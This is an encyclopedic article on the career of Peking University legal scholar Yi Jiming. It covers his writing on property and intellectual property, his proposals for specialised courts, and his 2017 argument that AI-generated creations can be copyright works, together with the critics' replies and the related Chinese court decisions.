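# Yi Jiming: career and work of a Peking University intellectual property scholar

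## Education, first posts and writing on private law, to 2010

Yi Jiming (易继明) is a Chinese legal scholar who has taught at Peking University since 2011 and works on civil law, intellectual property and legal theory. Peking University Law School's *Full-time Faculty* page lists Yi as a professor of civil and commercial law. Readers outside that field mostly know Yi for one 2017 article on whether things created by artificial intelligence count as "works" in copyright law. It was an early Chinese discussion of the question, and later writers on AI and copyright have cited it often.

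Private law governs relations between private parties. Jiang (2016), in *论私法的公共性维度* ("On the public dimension of private law"), quotes a description of its scope as the property people own and use, the harm they cause or avoid causing, and the contracts they make or break. Intellectual property means legal rights over intangible things such as inventions, brands and creative works. In the preamble to its agreement on the subject, the World Trade Organization declares that these are private rights. Wu (2003), in *知识产权的私权与人权属性* ("Intellectual property as private right and human right"), starts from that declaration. The declaration helps explain why a civil lawyer might regard patents and copyright as part of their field.

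In Chinese copyright law, a work is a creation that meets the statute's conditions for protection, including originality, which requires independent creation and some minimum of creativity. Li (2006), in *知的財産権の観念について* ("On the idea of intellectual property rights"), recounts a case in which a broadcasting newspaper in Guangxi sued a coal miners' newspaper for copying its television listings without permission. The first court dismissed the claim, holding that the listings lacked originality and so were not a work. The appeal court agreed that they were not a work but found for the plaintiff because it had put labour into them and deserved protection for the result. In the early 2000s, Yi kept returning to the question of whether labour can give rise to a legal right where the statute grants none.

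### Degrees and posts

Two published records of these years conflict. One is Peking University Law School's English faculty page, *Professor Yi Jiming, Civil and Commercial Law* (2014), and the other is the author note to Yi (2018), *私法(第15辑第1卷,总第29卷)*, a volume of the journal *Private Law*.

| | Peking University Law School, English page | Yi, author note of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's and master's degrees in law | 1990 and 1999, "Zhongnan University of Politics and Law" | no entry |
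| Doctorate in law, 2002 | Zhongnan | Peking University |
| From 2002 | researcher, Institute of Law, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, to 2006 | exceptional promotion to professor at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, 2002 |
| Columbia Law School | visiting scholar, 2005-2006 | senior visiting scholar, August 2005 to July 2006 |
| 2006-2010 | professor and dean, Huazhong law school | no entry |

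Yi's posts are easier to establish than the doctorate. A note to an article Yi published in 2005 identifies the author as a professor at the Academy's Institute of Law, in Beijing. The dateline of an essay from the same period says Yi drafted it in Beijing in August 2004 and revised it at Columbia in October 2005. The faculty page is therefore better supported for the middle of the period, but not for its beginning, since nothing from 2002 itself places Yi at the Academy. Yi may well also have been promoted to professor at Huazhong, in Wuhan, and could have moved to Beijing afterwards. The 2005 article suggests a tie to Huazhong, as Yi discusses a case from a Wuhan court, thanks a Huazhong law professor for German materials and cites a Huazhong master's thesis.

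The faculty page and the author note disagree about where Yi took the doctorate, and there is no third document to check them against. Both contain errors (the faculty page lists "Property Intellectual Law" among the research fields, and the author note garbles the English title of a leading law journal), so neither is clearly more reliable on that basis. Yi probably knew what the author note said when it was printed, and people seldom misremember where they took a doctorate, whereas a copying error could easily go unnoticed in the faculty page's list of three degrees from one university. Peking University, as given in the author note, is therefore slightly more likely, though only the thesis record would settle the question.

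### The classical model and the labour theory

The 2018 author note also lists a book, 《私法精神与制度选择》, whose full title means roughly "The spirit of private law and the choice of institutions: the historical meaning of the classical model of continental private law". The note gives neither a date nor a summary, so the book's thesis cannot be determined from it. Yi's articles from around the same time show what kind of history was involved. A 2001 article discusses the collectivist character of Germanic property law, in which *Gewere*, a person's factual control over a thing, was a stronger position than mere possession in Roman law.

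The argument of Yi's 2000 article 《评财产权劳动学说》 ("On the labour theory of property") is better documented, because both Yi and a critic later restated it. The article discusses John Locke's theory that people own their bodies, therefore their labour, and therefore whatever they take from nature's common stock by mixing their labour with it, at least where "enough and as good" remains for everyone else. Li summarises Yi's reading in three claims. First, Locke's doctrine of innate rights puts the individual's right first and so supports strong, even absolute, ownership. Second, labour gives property a legitimate basis and gives social development its core value. Third, because a creation extends its maker's personality, property is grounded in the person as well as in their labour.

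The claim about personality goes further than the claim about labour, because a person can put effort into a field or a programme table without expressing their personality in it. An argument that rests on both claims has to account for cases where only one holds, and Li's summary does not address them.

### Property as a kind of happiness

Yi's essay *财产本身就是一种幸福* ("Property itself is a kind of happiness"), drafted in August 2004, approaches property through feeling. Yi explains that it began as a preface to a colleague's collection. The preface never appeared, and the revised text became the afterword to the tenth volume of *Private Law*, marking the 2005 debates over China's draft property statute. Yi called it an academic jotting that could not set out the whole theory. Yi (2011), a full article titled *财产权的三维价值* ("The three-dimensional value of property rights"), keeps the essay's structure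 and much of its wording, and adds legal examples and some second thoughts.

Yi begins the essay by admitting that its title, which equates property with happiness, is bad grammar, because property is a thing and happiness is a feeling. The title means that having property makes people happy. In the rest of the essay, Yi divides that happiness into the pleasures of owning, acquiring and using property.

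Yi begins with ownership and the early Roman landholder, whose bounded plot was something like a small sovereign territory. Its borders were sacred, as a city's walls were, its holder could defend it by any means, and the state's administration stopped at the boundary. Yi also cites Aristotle's remark that regarding a thing as one's own makes a great difference to one's feelings, and a mock property label by the American legal philosopher Felix Cohen. In the label, a private citizen warns the world to keep off without permission, and the state endorses the warning. Yi is most interested in the endorsement, because there private right and public power serve the same end.

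Yi takes the idea of the pleasure of acquiring from Jeremy Bentham, who distinguished the enjoyment of gaining a thing from the later enjoyment of having it. Yi adds a condition: people must believe that owning the thing is legitimate, since nobody enjoys pursuing what they have learned to find shameful. He therefore discusses socialist law at length. The Soviet Russian civil code let citizens own their earnings and savings, a home and household goods, but forbade them to use any of it to gain income that did not come from labour. Yi argues that under the ideology behind such rules, wealth became a mark of exploitation, so the pleasure of acquiring disappeared and the pleasure of owning lost its source.

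The essay turns to technology when it discusses the use of property. Before 1980 the United States government kept most patents on inventions it had paid for, on the principle that whoever invests should benefit. Many of those patents went unused. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities and small businesses hold and license such inventions, while the government kept a right to use them free of charge when needed. Yi reports that the universities' share of American patents rose from 1 to 3 per cent and that one estimate put the gain to the economy at 24.8 billion dollars. Japan passed a similar law in 1999. Yi concludes that under these laws the inventor's private interest coincides with the public's, and that property makes people happy through what others can do with it.

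In the 2011 version, Yi attaches a legal concept to each pleasure. Owning marks the boundary of a property *right*. Acquiring is the enjoyment of property *power*. Using rests on property *capacity*, which is what a person's assets qualify that person to do. For example, Chinese law required an insurance company to have at least 200 million yuan in registered capital. Capacity is meant to be the centre of the theory because it keeps power over things from becoming mere force.

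The account of owning is the most persuasive part, since it helps explain why people resist intrusion. It shows that people are attached to what they have, but does not quite show that having it makes them happy. The evidence added in 2011, on possessive behaviour in animals and on early human societies, has the same weakness. Yi partly concedes the point there by quoting Richard Posner, the best-known advocate of economic analysis in law, on how more wealth need not bring more happiness.

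The passage on socialism is overstated. By Yi's own account, the Soviet code let people keep their wages, savings and a house, so they could still acquire things by working, and any pleasure they lost was due more to ideology than to the text of the law. The essay also offers little to people who own nothing. Yi notes only that few Romans could enjoy this kind of happiness.

The main difficulty is with the pleasure of using. Up to that point "happiness" means something an owner feels. With the Bayh-Dole Act it comes to mean general welfare, and the argument works only if the two go together. Sometimes they do, although the patent figures show growth after the Act but cannot show how much of it the Act caused. In other cases they conflict, as in the rent control cases that Yi discusses under the pleasure of using in the 2011 article. In one of these, *Block v. Hirsh* (1921), a landlord in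 Washington wanted a tenant out at the end of the lease, and the tenant stayed on under a local rent law. Justice Holmes upheld the law because housing is a necessity of life. That may be good policy, but the landlord lost what the tenant gained, and the theory gives no way to weigh one against the other. Yi's answer is that an account built on the state and the individual must also include "society", a conclusion Yi admits in the article is hardly new.

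Yi did use the theory to judge legislation. In the 2005 afterword, Yi complained that the drafters of the property statute were retreating from the protection of private property added to the constitution in 2004. Six years later, Yi still found the detailed rules of the statute, passed in 2007, unremarkable, but credited it with protecting private, collective and state property equally.

### Labour and technology

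*知识产权的观念* ("The idea of intellectual property") (Yi, 2005), the article already mentioned, is Yi's earliest sustained writing on technology that can be dated. Yi uses the example of an apple. Whoever finds a wild apple owns it by taking it, and a farmer owns an apple by planting and harvesting. A modern grower may first improve the seed or the method of cultivation, and then grow and own a new kind of apple. Owning the fruit, however, does not include owning the improvement, which other people can easily copy. Yi counts at least five kinds of right that might cover the improvement under Chinese law, from plant variety rights to trade secrets. Yi considers this a bad sign, because lawyers use many labels when they have not yet understood what they are labelling.

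The article's central case is harder. In January 2000 three engineers in Hubei province, using their own test method, found a design fault in a series of surveying instruments made by the Japanese company Sokkia. Over a narrow range of angles, the instruments introduced errors of up to 20 arcseconds, ten times the stated tolerance. The engineers faxed the company's Shanghai office with requests that included a reasonable consulting fee. Six company representatives came that afternoon and, without a signed contract, the engineers showed them the fault and a way to correct it. Sokkia later replaced its customers' faulty chips for free, and its president wrote to acknowledge the engineers' help, but the company paid them nothing. The engineers sued for 10 million yuan, claiming infringement of a "right in technical achievements".

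The court in Wuhan treated the discovery as a possible trade secret and rejected the claim, because the information was useful only in connection with Sokkia's product and the engineers had volunteered it. Yi thinks both reasons are wrong, because an improvement to a product is still useful and telling the other side something during negotiations does not make it public. But Yi also sees that if the engineers had an exclusive right, Sokkia might owe them a fee for every chip it replaced, and the owners of faulty instruments might have to pay before having them repaired.

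Yi's solution starts from Locke, arguing that mental labour is labour, so its results deserve respect even where no statute covers them. In Yi's view, judges should therefore treat intellectual property as part of private law and use the ordinary law of property, contract and tort to fill gaps in the special statutes. Yi also approves of the existing limits on protection, listing fixed terms, exceptions for certain uses, and compulsory licences.

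Li, who had been the engineers' lawyer on appeal, replied the next year that the case raised no such deep questions. The engineers had disclosed their secret in negotiations, as the court found, and the remaining dispute was over the fee for a technical service. Li objects more broadly that labour cannot show where a right ends, and borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars has mixed labour with that plot or with the whole uninhabited universe. Ideas have even vaguer edges than land, and every new one builds on other people's work, so labour alone would give many people a claim to each creation. Li concludes that only legislation should create intellectual property rights, and points to the House of Lords, which in 1774 refused authors a perpetual common-law copyright after the statutory term expired.

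How much Yi and Li disagree depends on what Yi wants the judge to award. Li accepts that tort and unfair-competition law can protect an interest without turning it into an intellectual property right, so Li has little to object to if Yi means only that Sokkia should have paid the engineers for their help. But if Yi means a right that also binds third parties, Li's objection is strong, and Yi already raises most of it when asking about the replacement chips and the customers' repairs.

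## Intellectual property at Peking University, from 2011

Yi moved to Peking University Law School in 2011, after serving as dean in Wuhan. The school's faculty page, dated September 2014, lists him as a professor, while his 2018 author note gives his title as "research fellow" (研究员). At Chinese universities, 研究员 is the top grade for research staff and is equal in rank to full professor, and colleagues commonly use "professor" for both. Peking University Law School (2018) did so when it reported a lecture by "Professor Yi Jiming" on 24 April 2018, weeks before the volume with the author note came out.

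Later records all give Yi's title as professor. The most recent dated one, Nanchang University Law School's *Professor Yi Jiming from Peking University graced the Law School*, is about a lecture on 19 October 2023. It also lists him as a doctoral supervisor and as director of Peking University's International Intellectual Property Research Center.

### A civil lawyer in the intellectual property school

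Yi also taught in Peking University's intellectual property school. According to the school's prospectus, *知识产权法专业方向* ("Specialisation in intellectual property law"), the university opened an interdisciplinary centre for intellectual property teaching and research in December 1986, one of the first in China to work only on this subject. The school was founded in 1993 with money from the chairman of a Hong Kong communications group, and was the first of its kind at a Chinese university. It reports to the university but is attached to the law school. A vice-president of the Supreme People's Court and the head of the patent office served as vice-chairmen of its board. By 2012 it had enrolled 1,155 students, including 44 doctoral students.

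The prospectus lists five current teachers and their fields. Yi's fields are civil law, intellectual property, jurisprudence, and science and technology law. He is the only one who lists civil law. The others work on patents, copyright, trademarks, biotechnology, the internet or international economic law. The prospectus lists courses and teachers separately, so it is unclear which courses Yi taught.

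The programme took about thirty master's students a year. Applicants had to submit an analysis of an intellectual property problem or case, at least 3,000 characters long. According to a later version of the prospectus, students took three credits each in general intellectual property law, patents, trademarks and copyright, and four credits each in the general part of civil law and its detailed rules. They spent more time on civil law than on any one branch of intellectual property. This is consistent with Yi's view of intellectual property as part of private law, but there is no evidence that he helped design the plan, and Chinese law degrees normally include a good deal of civil law.

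Zhang Ping, not Yi, ran the school day to day as executive vice-dean. Zhang, a specialist in internet law, still had that title in the speakers' biographies for Peking University Law School's *The Second Annual U.S.-China Entertainment Law Conference* (2017).

### The research centre

The International Intellectual Property Research Center, which Yi directs, is a different body. It was active by June 2014, when it co-sponsored a talk by the Beijing lawyer Yang Anjin on malicious intellectual property lawsuits. Peking University Law School's *Lecture Notice* (2014) lists Yi as the commentator, with the law school as his only affiliation, so he may not have been director yet. The law school's *Professor Yi Jiming's think tank achievement won the highest award* records that he was director when he won the top prize in a 2020 national competition for think-tank work, run by a *Guangming Daily*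 research centre and a Nanjing University centre.

The centre may be older than Yi's time in Beijing. Peking University's *Unveiling Ceremony of PKU International Intellectual Property Program* (2008) describes the launch of a similar body on 17 December 2008. The national patent office, now the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), translated that body's name as "institute" in *Tian Lipu Attends the Unveiling Ceremony of the Institute for International*, which also mentions an American partner organisation. If this is the same body under another name, Yi took over the centre rather than founding it, because he was still in Wuhan in 2008.

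In November 2025 the university and CNIPA also launched an International Intellectual Property Academy at a forum in Shenzhen (Peking University School of Transnational Law, 2026). It is unclear whether Yi or his centre is involved.

### Editing *Private Law*

Throughout these years Yi also edited *Private Law*. The journal's starting date has to be estimated from its volume numbers. Yi's essay on happiness closed the tenth volume, around 2005, and the twenty-ninth appeared in May 2018. If volumes came out at roughly the same pace before 2005 as after, the journal began around 2000. Huazhong University of Science and Technology Press, in Wuhan, published the 2018 volume, so Yi's tie to Huazhong continued after his move.

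The May 2018 volume shows how wide the journal's scope had become. It has seventeen papers on technology, finance and law, and a translation of a British regulator's document on "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out new financial products under supervision. Two of the papers also discuss sandboxes, and others cover online loans to students, crowdfunding, monopoly cases over patent licences, and borrowing against "future copyright", the copyright in works that do not yet exist. Wang Defu writes about the uses of artificial intelligence in finance and the legal response to its risks. Much of this is not private law in the strict sense, since a sandbox or a monopoly case depends on what the state permits.

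Yi's own contribution is the afterword, a speech on the main problems in the study of entertainment law. He gave it to an association of film and television lawyers in Beijing, at its annual meeting for 2017. Entertainment law mostly combines contract law, copyright and people's rights over their name and image, so a civil lawyer would find much of it familiar.

The journal also published work on how intellectual property fits into private law. In an article translated as "Intellectual Property", the German scholar Ansgar Ohly explains that German lawyers usually speak of "industrial property and copyright" and have no single term for both. He answers the objections to using "intellectual property" as the general term, and argues that treating patents, trademarks and copyright as one field helps with both practical problems and scholarship.

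In China the equivalent question was whether the new Civil Code should have a separate book on intellectual property. He Xingxing and Hu Fengbin argue for one in an article in *Private Law* on the choice of legislative model. They start from the World Trade Organization's statement that intellectual property rights are private rights, reasoning that a civil code is the basic law of private rights and would be incomplete without them. They answer the objection that patents and trademarks depend heavily on public law, such as rules on examination and registration, by arguing that rights in land and goods do too, yet nobody removes those from the code. The book they propose would contain general rules and sections on patents, trademarks and copyright, and would leave procedure to other statutes.

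The Civil Code of 2020 has no separate book on intellectual property. In *《民法典》知识产权条款立法研究* (2020) ("A study of the intellectual property clauses of the Civil Code"), Liu Qiang and Sun Qingshan call the code's method "linking", in which individual clauses connect the code to the separate patent, trademark and copyright statutes. They think this avoids the technical difficulty and cost of a full book, but they also list ways the clauses could be improved. One issue is whether a licence survives when the owner sells the right. A company that has paid to use a patent would like this security, which tenants in China already have when their landlord sells the house.

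He and Hu's argument from private rights is not enough to support their conclusion, because company law and insurance law also govern private rights and both work from separate statutes. The practical issue is whether judges can apply general civil law where the patent statute has no rule, and linking clauses can allow that. Yi's 2005 article, in which he asked judges to fill gaps this way, is therefore compatible with either design.

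### Personal information

In April 2018, Yi lectured on protecting personal information through civil law, according to Peking University Law School. He drew on Chinese and foreign legislation to analyse the right to personal information in the General Provisions of the Civil Law, the 2017 statute that later became the opening part of the Civil Code, and discussed what further legislation might follow. The lecture was part of the law school's first training course on personal information protection, which ran from 21 to 25 April. Zhang Ping spoke on big data and the European Union's data protection regulation, and Xue Jun, the law school's vice-dean, compared Chinese and European approaches.

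Under the civil-law route, a person sues the company that misused their data, whereas under the regulatory route an official investigates and imposes a fine. Suing gives the victim some control and perhaps compensation, but each person's loss from a leak is usually small and hard to prove, so few people will sue. Much also depends on whether the law grants a right or merely protects an interest, which was also the difficulty in the Sokkia case. The General Provisions protect personal information without calling it a right. The law school's summary uses the word "right", though that may be the summary writer's wording.

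The lecture is modest evidence that Yi was turning to digital questions. It was one session in a course on a set theme, and his article on AI and copyright had appeared the year before. The prospectus also listed science and technology law among his fields, so the interest was not new.

### Specialised courts

Yi's 2005 proposal relied heavily on judges. In October 2018 he published a plan for the courts where those judges would sit, *构建知识产权大司法体制* ("Building an overarching judicial system for intellectual property"), in the law school's journal *中外法学* (*Peking University Law Journal*).

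Chinese scholars proposed special courts for intellectual property in the 1990s, as Cao Xinming recounts in *建立知识产权法院* ("Establishing intellectual property courts"), but the leadership did not respond at the time. In June 2008 the State Council's national intellectual property strategy called for exploring an appeals court for such cases, and a Communist Party decision of November 2013 backed the creation of intellectual property courts. Courts opened in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2014 on a three-year trial. According to a Japan Patent Office study of specialised courts, they heard first-instance cases on technical subjects such as patents, plant varieties and software. There was still no national court to hear appeals from all of them, so courts in different regions could settle the same legal question differently.

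Yi makes five proposals:

- The specialised courts should hear both first-instance cases and appeals, and above them there should be a national intellectual property high court or a circuit court of the Supreme People's Court.
- There should be ten to thirteen of these courts, in major cities, with branch tribunals elsewhere.
- Each should hear civil, administrative and criminal cases together.
- Judges should have the power to decide whether an intellectual property right is valid.
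- Technical investigators should assist the judges, alongside consulted experts, expert lay assessors and forensic appraisal.

The third proposal, which Chinese lawyers call "three-in-one", is to have the same judges hear civil, administrative and criminal intellectual property cases. When a seller is accused of counterfeiting, for example, the brand owner may sue, a regulator may impose a fine that the seller contests in court, and a prosecutor may bring charges. If different judges hear each case, they can disagree about whether the seller infringed the trademark.

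In the fourth and most ambitious, Yi argues that courts should rule on patent validity themselves. A company sued over a patent often replies that the patent office should never have granted it. In China, the court hearing the infringement case cannot cancel the patent, so the company has to apply to the patent office, and the loser there can challenge the office's decision in a separate lawsuit. If the judges in that lawsuit disagree with the office, they generally send the matter back for a new decision, which the loser can challenge again. Yi blames a habit of thought in civil-law countries that gives administrative bodies the leading role.

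Yi expects the whole system to show the world that China gives intellectual property "strong protection", but the fourth proposal does not obviously have that effect. It would let a court immediately uphold or cancel a patent, which would make cases faster without necessarily favouring owners. Owners of good patents would gain and owners of weak ones would lose, which may be better than strong protection for everyone.

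It is also unclear how thirteen courts would handle the caseload. The Chinese courts' annual report, *中国法院知识产权司法保护状况（2019）* (2020), records 481,793 new intellectual property cases of all kinds in 2019, 44 per cent more than the year before. That would be about 37,000 per court. Ordinary courts would have to keep most of the simple cases, or the branch tribunals would have to be much larger than one would expect of a branch.

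By 2020 China had a national body, the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal, whose annual report for that year is noted in *知识产权南湖快讯* (2021), a university newsletter on intellectual property. Because the tribunal sits inside the Supreme People's Court, it is closer to the circuit court Yi suggested than to a separate high court. Yi's article should not be credited with this, however, because he was joining an official discussion that was already ten years old. Nearly two years before the article, the court's vice-president Tao Kaiyuan had said that China was exploring an appeals court, as China Daily's *New Appeals Court to Handle Patent Disputes* (2016) reported, and the court's president raised the gap with the national legislature in August 2017.

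### Intellectual property between countries

Yi next wrote about international intellectual property in *后疫情时代"再全球化"进程中的知识产权博弈* ("The contest over intellectual property in post-pandemic 're-globalisation'"), after Covid-19 had closed borders and interrupted trade in 2020. The United States and Japan, both exporters of intellectual property, were then planning to rebuild supply chains at home. Yi argued that this retreat was temporary and that the pandemic would speed up a "re-globalisation" already under way. The pandemic had also drawn attention to public health, biodiversity and traditional knowledge, on which poorer countries often want limits to intellectual property or rights of their own. He therefore thought rich and poor countries might find a better balance between protection and the public interest.

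He recommends that China widen the scope of protection to attract innovation in fields such as biotechnology and new materials. He also recommends that it support the World Intellectual Property Organization and the World Trade Organization while pressing both to reform. In his view, China should use cooperation against the disease to build trade ties, including in small groups of countries, and continue its own reform and opening.

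Yi's first recommendation, wider protection in biotechnology, fits badly with the hope for balance. It means more patents on medicines and tests, the patents that poorer countries most wanted to limit during the pandemic. His position makes more sense as advice to a country that expects to own many such patents. His forecast about trade was also bold for such an early date, when the evidence he cites about supply chains pointed the other way. He was still working on this subject in October 2023, when he lectured at Nanchang on international intellectual property and relations between China and the United States.

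## The 2017 article on AI-generated works and its reception

Yi published 《人工智能创作物是作品吗？》 ("Are the creations of artificial intelligence works?") in the fifth issue of 2017 of *Science of Law*, the journal of Northwest University of Political Science and Law. By then, software had been writing published news stories for several years. Hu Guang (2018), in *人工智能生成对象版权法基本理论探讨* ("Basic copyright theory of AI-generated objects"), reports that software at the Associated Press had written 4,400 stories on company earnings by the end of 2014. In September 2015, the Chinese internet company Tencent published a story by its program Dreamwriter on a 2 per cent rise in consumer prices. The law firm Gowling WLG lists similar programs at the news app Toutiao and the state news agency Xinhua.

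On 19 May 2017, a Chinese publisher released a book of modern verse by Xiaoice, Microsoft's chatbot. According to the legal scholars Dai and Jin, the program had studied 519 poets and written more than 10,000 poems, of which only a small fraction went into the book. The printed edition sold out. If a person chose the poems, that choice may have been creative, since copyright law has long recognised that selecting and arranging material can be. It was much less clear whether each individual poem counted as a work under copyright law.

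The State Council's *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which set out national AI policy, is dated 8 July, so Yi may well have been writing before it appeared. *论智能机器人创作物的著作权保护* ("On copyright protection for the creations of intelligent robots"; Shi Guanbin, 2018) comes closest to stating a reason for Yi's article, which it cites for the point that commercial interest was driving AI research as the technology came into practical use.

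Yi was an early writer on AI-generated works, but not the first. Hu's and Shi's articles cite a 2016 paper by Cao Yuan in favour of copyright for AI creations and one by Xiong Qi from earlier in 2017. The issue of *Science of Law* that carried Yi's article also had at least three others on AI, by Wu Handong, Liang Zhiwen and Wang Qian. Wang is a prominent opponent of protection for AI-generated works, but his article cannot be a reply to Yi's published text because the two appeared in the same issue.

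### The argument

In Shi's summary, Yi holds that originality must be an objective standard and that a court should not rule out protection merely because no human appears to have created the work. Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2025), in *论著作权法中作品独创性的判断方法* ("On the method of judging originality in copyright law"), cite Yi for the test, in which the court looks at the form of the output and checks whether it is the same as an existing work. Yi treats the output as a derivative work that the AI makes from the copyright in its own design. He centers the rights on the owner of the AI system, partly because he thinks a sensible allocation will promote the technology.

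Yi first decides from the text alone whether it is a work, and only then who should hold the right. This order lets him avoid the usual argument against protection, which is that a work needs an author, an author must be a person, and so a text without a human author is not a work. Because he gives the right to the machine's owner, he does not need to make the machine a legal person.

Other scholars reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Shi reports that Liang wanted to rebuild copyright theory around human readers, so that the audience's response would matter more than the source. Xiong, whom Hu quotes, made the practical argument that once readers cannot tell machine writing from human writing, a court may have no evidence of how a text was produced. This is perhaps the best argument for an objective standard, because a rule that denies copyright to machine text mainly hurts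 people who admit to using a machine.

Under Yi's approach, Tencent's 2015 story on consumer prices, which has the form of a news article, would be a work if its wording differed from earlier articles and showed some minimum of creativity. The court would not need to find out whether an engineer contributed to it. Anyone could still report the 2 per cent figure, because copyright protects wording and not facts. As the owner of Dreamwriter, Tencent would hold the copyright and could sue a website that copied the story.

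The example becomes harder if two newspapers rent the same program and feed it the same figures. They might publish identical stories a minute apart. If originality means being different from what already exists, the second story is not original. But copyright law normally protects both writers when they produce the same text independently, so a court would have to find out whether the second newspaper copied the first. Because neither newspaper owns the program, an owner-centred rule would also give the software company the rights in both stories, unless the newspapers' contracts said otherwise.

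The idea of a derivative work is the weakest part of the argument. A translation or film of a novel reuses the novel's expression, but a story by Dreamwriter contains none of Dreamwriter's code, though it may contain sentences that programmers wrote into a template. Xiaoice's poems probably owe more to the 519 poets than to anything Microsoft's engineers wrote, so by the same reasoning those poets or their heirs would have a better claim to the poems than Microsoft has.

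Yi's rule that copyright belongs to the AI's owner also suited the AI people imagined in 2017 better than the AI they use now. Hu expected companies to sell AI devices to the public, so that ownership, and with it the copyright, would pass from designers to buyers. Instead, most people use AI as an online service that a company owns. A student who has a chatbot write a poem owns neither the model nor the computer it runs on, so Yi's rule, taken literally, would give the copyright in the poem to the chatbot's company.

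### Does the process of creation matter?

Wan and Li, both at Renmin University of China, name Yi in a footnote as one of several scholars who judge originality by the result. They criticize the group as a whole and do not go through Yi's text point by point. They think a court cannot judge whether a result is original without considering how someone produced it.

One of Wan and Li's examples is the artist Jean Tinguely, who built a drawing machine that made some 40,000 abstract pictures for the first Paris Biennale in 1959. The pictures all differed and none was a copy of someone else's work, yet Wan and Li think copyright law would hardly protect them. Someone who shares Yi's view could consistently accept that each picture is a work and that Tinguely, as the machine's owner, holds 40,000 copyrights, but the rule would then give a great many rights to anyone with a fast machine. Hu, who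 favours protection, worried that a flood of machine output would lower the value of human work, and suggested a management body to limit how much reached the market.

Wan and Li also argue that a test based only on results turns originality into novelty. Patent law requires novelty, meaning that a thing is new to the world, while a copyright work only has to originate with its author. The two newspapers with identical stories are an example. Yi could add independent creation as a separate condition, as Chinese law already does, but part of the test would then concern how the work was made.

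The more fundamental disagreement is about the purpose of originality. Wan and Li argue that because copyright gives one person a right against everyone else, a court needs a reason to connect the expression with that particular person. For them, the reason is that the person's will led to an act that produced the result. When a machine makes the choices, that connection is missing, however different the result looks from earlier works. Yi's owner-centred rule instead connects the output to a person through ownership of the machine. Wan and Li warn that allocating rights by investment would favour those with capital over individual creators. This objection applies strongly to Yi's rule, because companies own nearly all large AI systems.

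They also draw on Locke, arguing that although the amount of labour in a work is hard to measure, a court can tell whether there was any creative labour and should do so before judging the result. This argument is awkward for Yi, who had earlier defended Locke's labour theory of property. He could reply that the labour went into building the system, which would also explain why its owner should benefit. But building a program is not the same labour as writing each story it produces, and its builders already have copyright in the code. According to Shi, opponents of protection objected that the developer would get two rights for one intellectual effort.

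Supporters of the objective standard reply that a judge cannot observe a creator's thoughts or the act of creation. Wan and Li answer that civil and criminal courts routinely reconstruct past acts and intentions. They add that Chinese courts have looked closely at the creative process whenever they faced a new kind of expression, including sports broadcasts, video games, typefaces and musical fountains. They accept that comparing a work with earlier ones is a useful shortcut, because most original works differ from earlier ones and the comparison keeps judges from refusing protection just because a creator had no artistic intention.

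According to Shi, opponents around 2017 argued that a machine given the same material would always produce the same result, whereas several painters copying one photograph would produce different paintings, so only the painters had room for individual choice. Today's image generators usually produce a different picture each time, unless the user fixes the random starting point. Wan and Li now make nearly the opposite objection, that a small change in the settings can alter the picture so much that the user cannot have determined it. They compare repeatedly revising a prompt to picking up a leaf, throwing it away and picking up another, because in both cases the person finds the result rather than making it.

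The comparison fits poorly when a user asks for a particular composition and gets it, since nobody can choose what a leaf will look like. It fits better for the details, which the user only accepts or rejects. Neither version of the objection weakens Yi's own theory much, because he gives the right to the owner and so does not need to show that a user controlled the picture.

### Whom should copyright encourage?

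Yi also hoped that protection would help AI develop. Shi agreed, arguing that if anyone could use machine output freely, developers would have less reason to invest and fewer new works would appear.

In *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* ("On realising the functions of copyright law in the age of AI"), published in July 2026, Wan and Li dispute this kind of argument. They are responding to the legal scholar Jiang Ge and other recent supporters of protection, not to Yi. Jiang argues that the law rewards the effort photographers put into ordinary pictures and should do the same for people who work with AI. Wan and Li reply that copyright should avoid obstructing an industry but need not give it extra support, and that a government that wants more of something can subsidise it. They cite a United States Copyright Office report of January 2025, in which some AI companies said that the prospect of copyright in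 their systems' output gave them little incentive. They also repeat Wang Qian's observation that the American AI industry has grown without protection for images made by prompts alone.

The critics have the better evidence on this point. AI companies mostly earn money by selling access to their models, so who owns the output matters little to them. The incentive argument is stronger for businesses such as news publishers, which pay to run and check an automated service and lose readers if a rival copies each story within minutes. Wan and Li would leave such cases to unfair-competition law for now, much as Yi's critic Li was willing to do in the dispute over the surveying instruments.

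They also fear that protection would discourage people. They suggest that if image generators had arrived in the first half of the twentieth century, Salvador Dalí might have been an ordinary painter imitating them. Nobody can test that, and machines could fill the world with dreamlike pictures whether or not anyone owned the copyright. A more definite problem is that copyright would let the owner of a huge stock of machine images sue a later painter whose work came too close to one of them.

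A few years earlier, Wang Guozhu (2023), in *人工智能生成物可版权性判定中的人本逻辑* ("Humanistic logic in judging the copyrightability of AI products"), had argued that what he calls the "appearance" approach to originality misdirects the incentives of copyright and weakens the role of works as a dialogue between people. He would instead look for the creative contribution of the person who directly uses the AI. His objection applies to Yi's view, but his abstract does not mention Yi. Yang and Wang (2024), in *Reflection on the Objectivity of Copyright in AIGC*, defend copyright protection for AI output whether a court judges originality by the process or by the result. If they are right, supporters of such protection do not need Yi's objective standard.

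### What Chinese courts decided

The first important decision, by the Beijing Internet Court in 2019, denied copyright protection to a report on film-industry litigation that a law firm could generate with legal database software. The court accepted that the selection and analysis of the data showed some originality, but held that only a natural person can create a written work. It thought it too early to change the law on who can be an author. Neither the developer nor the user could sign the report as its author, and the court wanted a notice that software had generated it. Even so, the public could not use the report freely, because the developer and the user had both contributed something that deserved some legal protection.

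Yi would agree with much of this, since the court found originality in the output and wanted to protect the investment behind it. They disagree on whether a work needs a human author. The court required one, so originality was not enough to make the report a work.

In the Dreamwriter case, by contrast, a Shenzhen court held later in 2019 that an article by Tencent's program was a work and that Tencent owned the copyright. Li Yu (2023), in *中国におけるAI生成物の著作物性及び権利帰属に関する一考察* ("A study of copyrightability and ownership of AI products in China"), calls it the first Chinese judgment to treat AI-written text as a work. Yi's theory gives the same result for a different reason. The court considered the creative process as well as the outward form, and it treated the article as the work of a legal entity, a category Chinese law already had for works created under a company's direction. Tencent therefore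 owned the copyright as the organisation behind the article, not simply as the owner of the machine. Li Yu proposes that the holder of the data on which the AI relies could also own such rights, alone or jointly with others involved.

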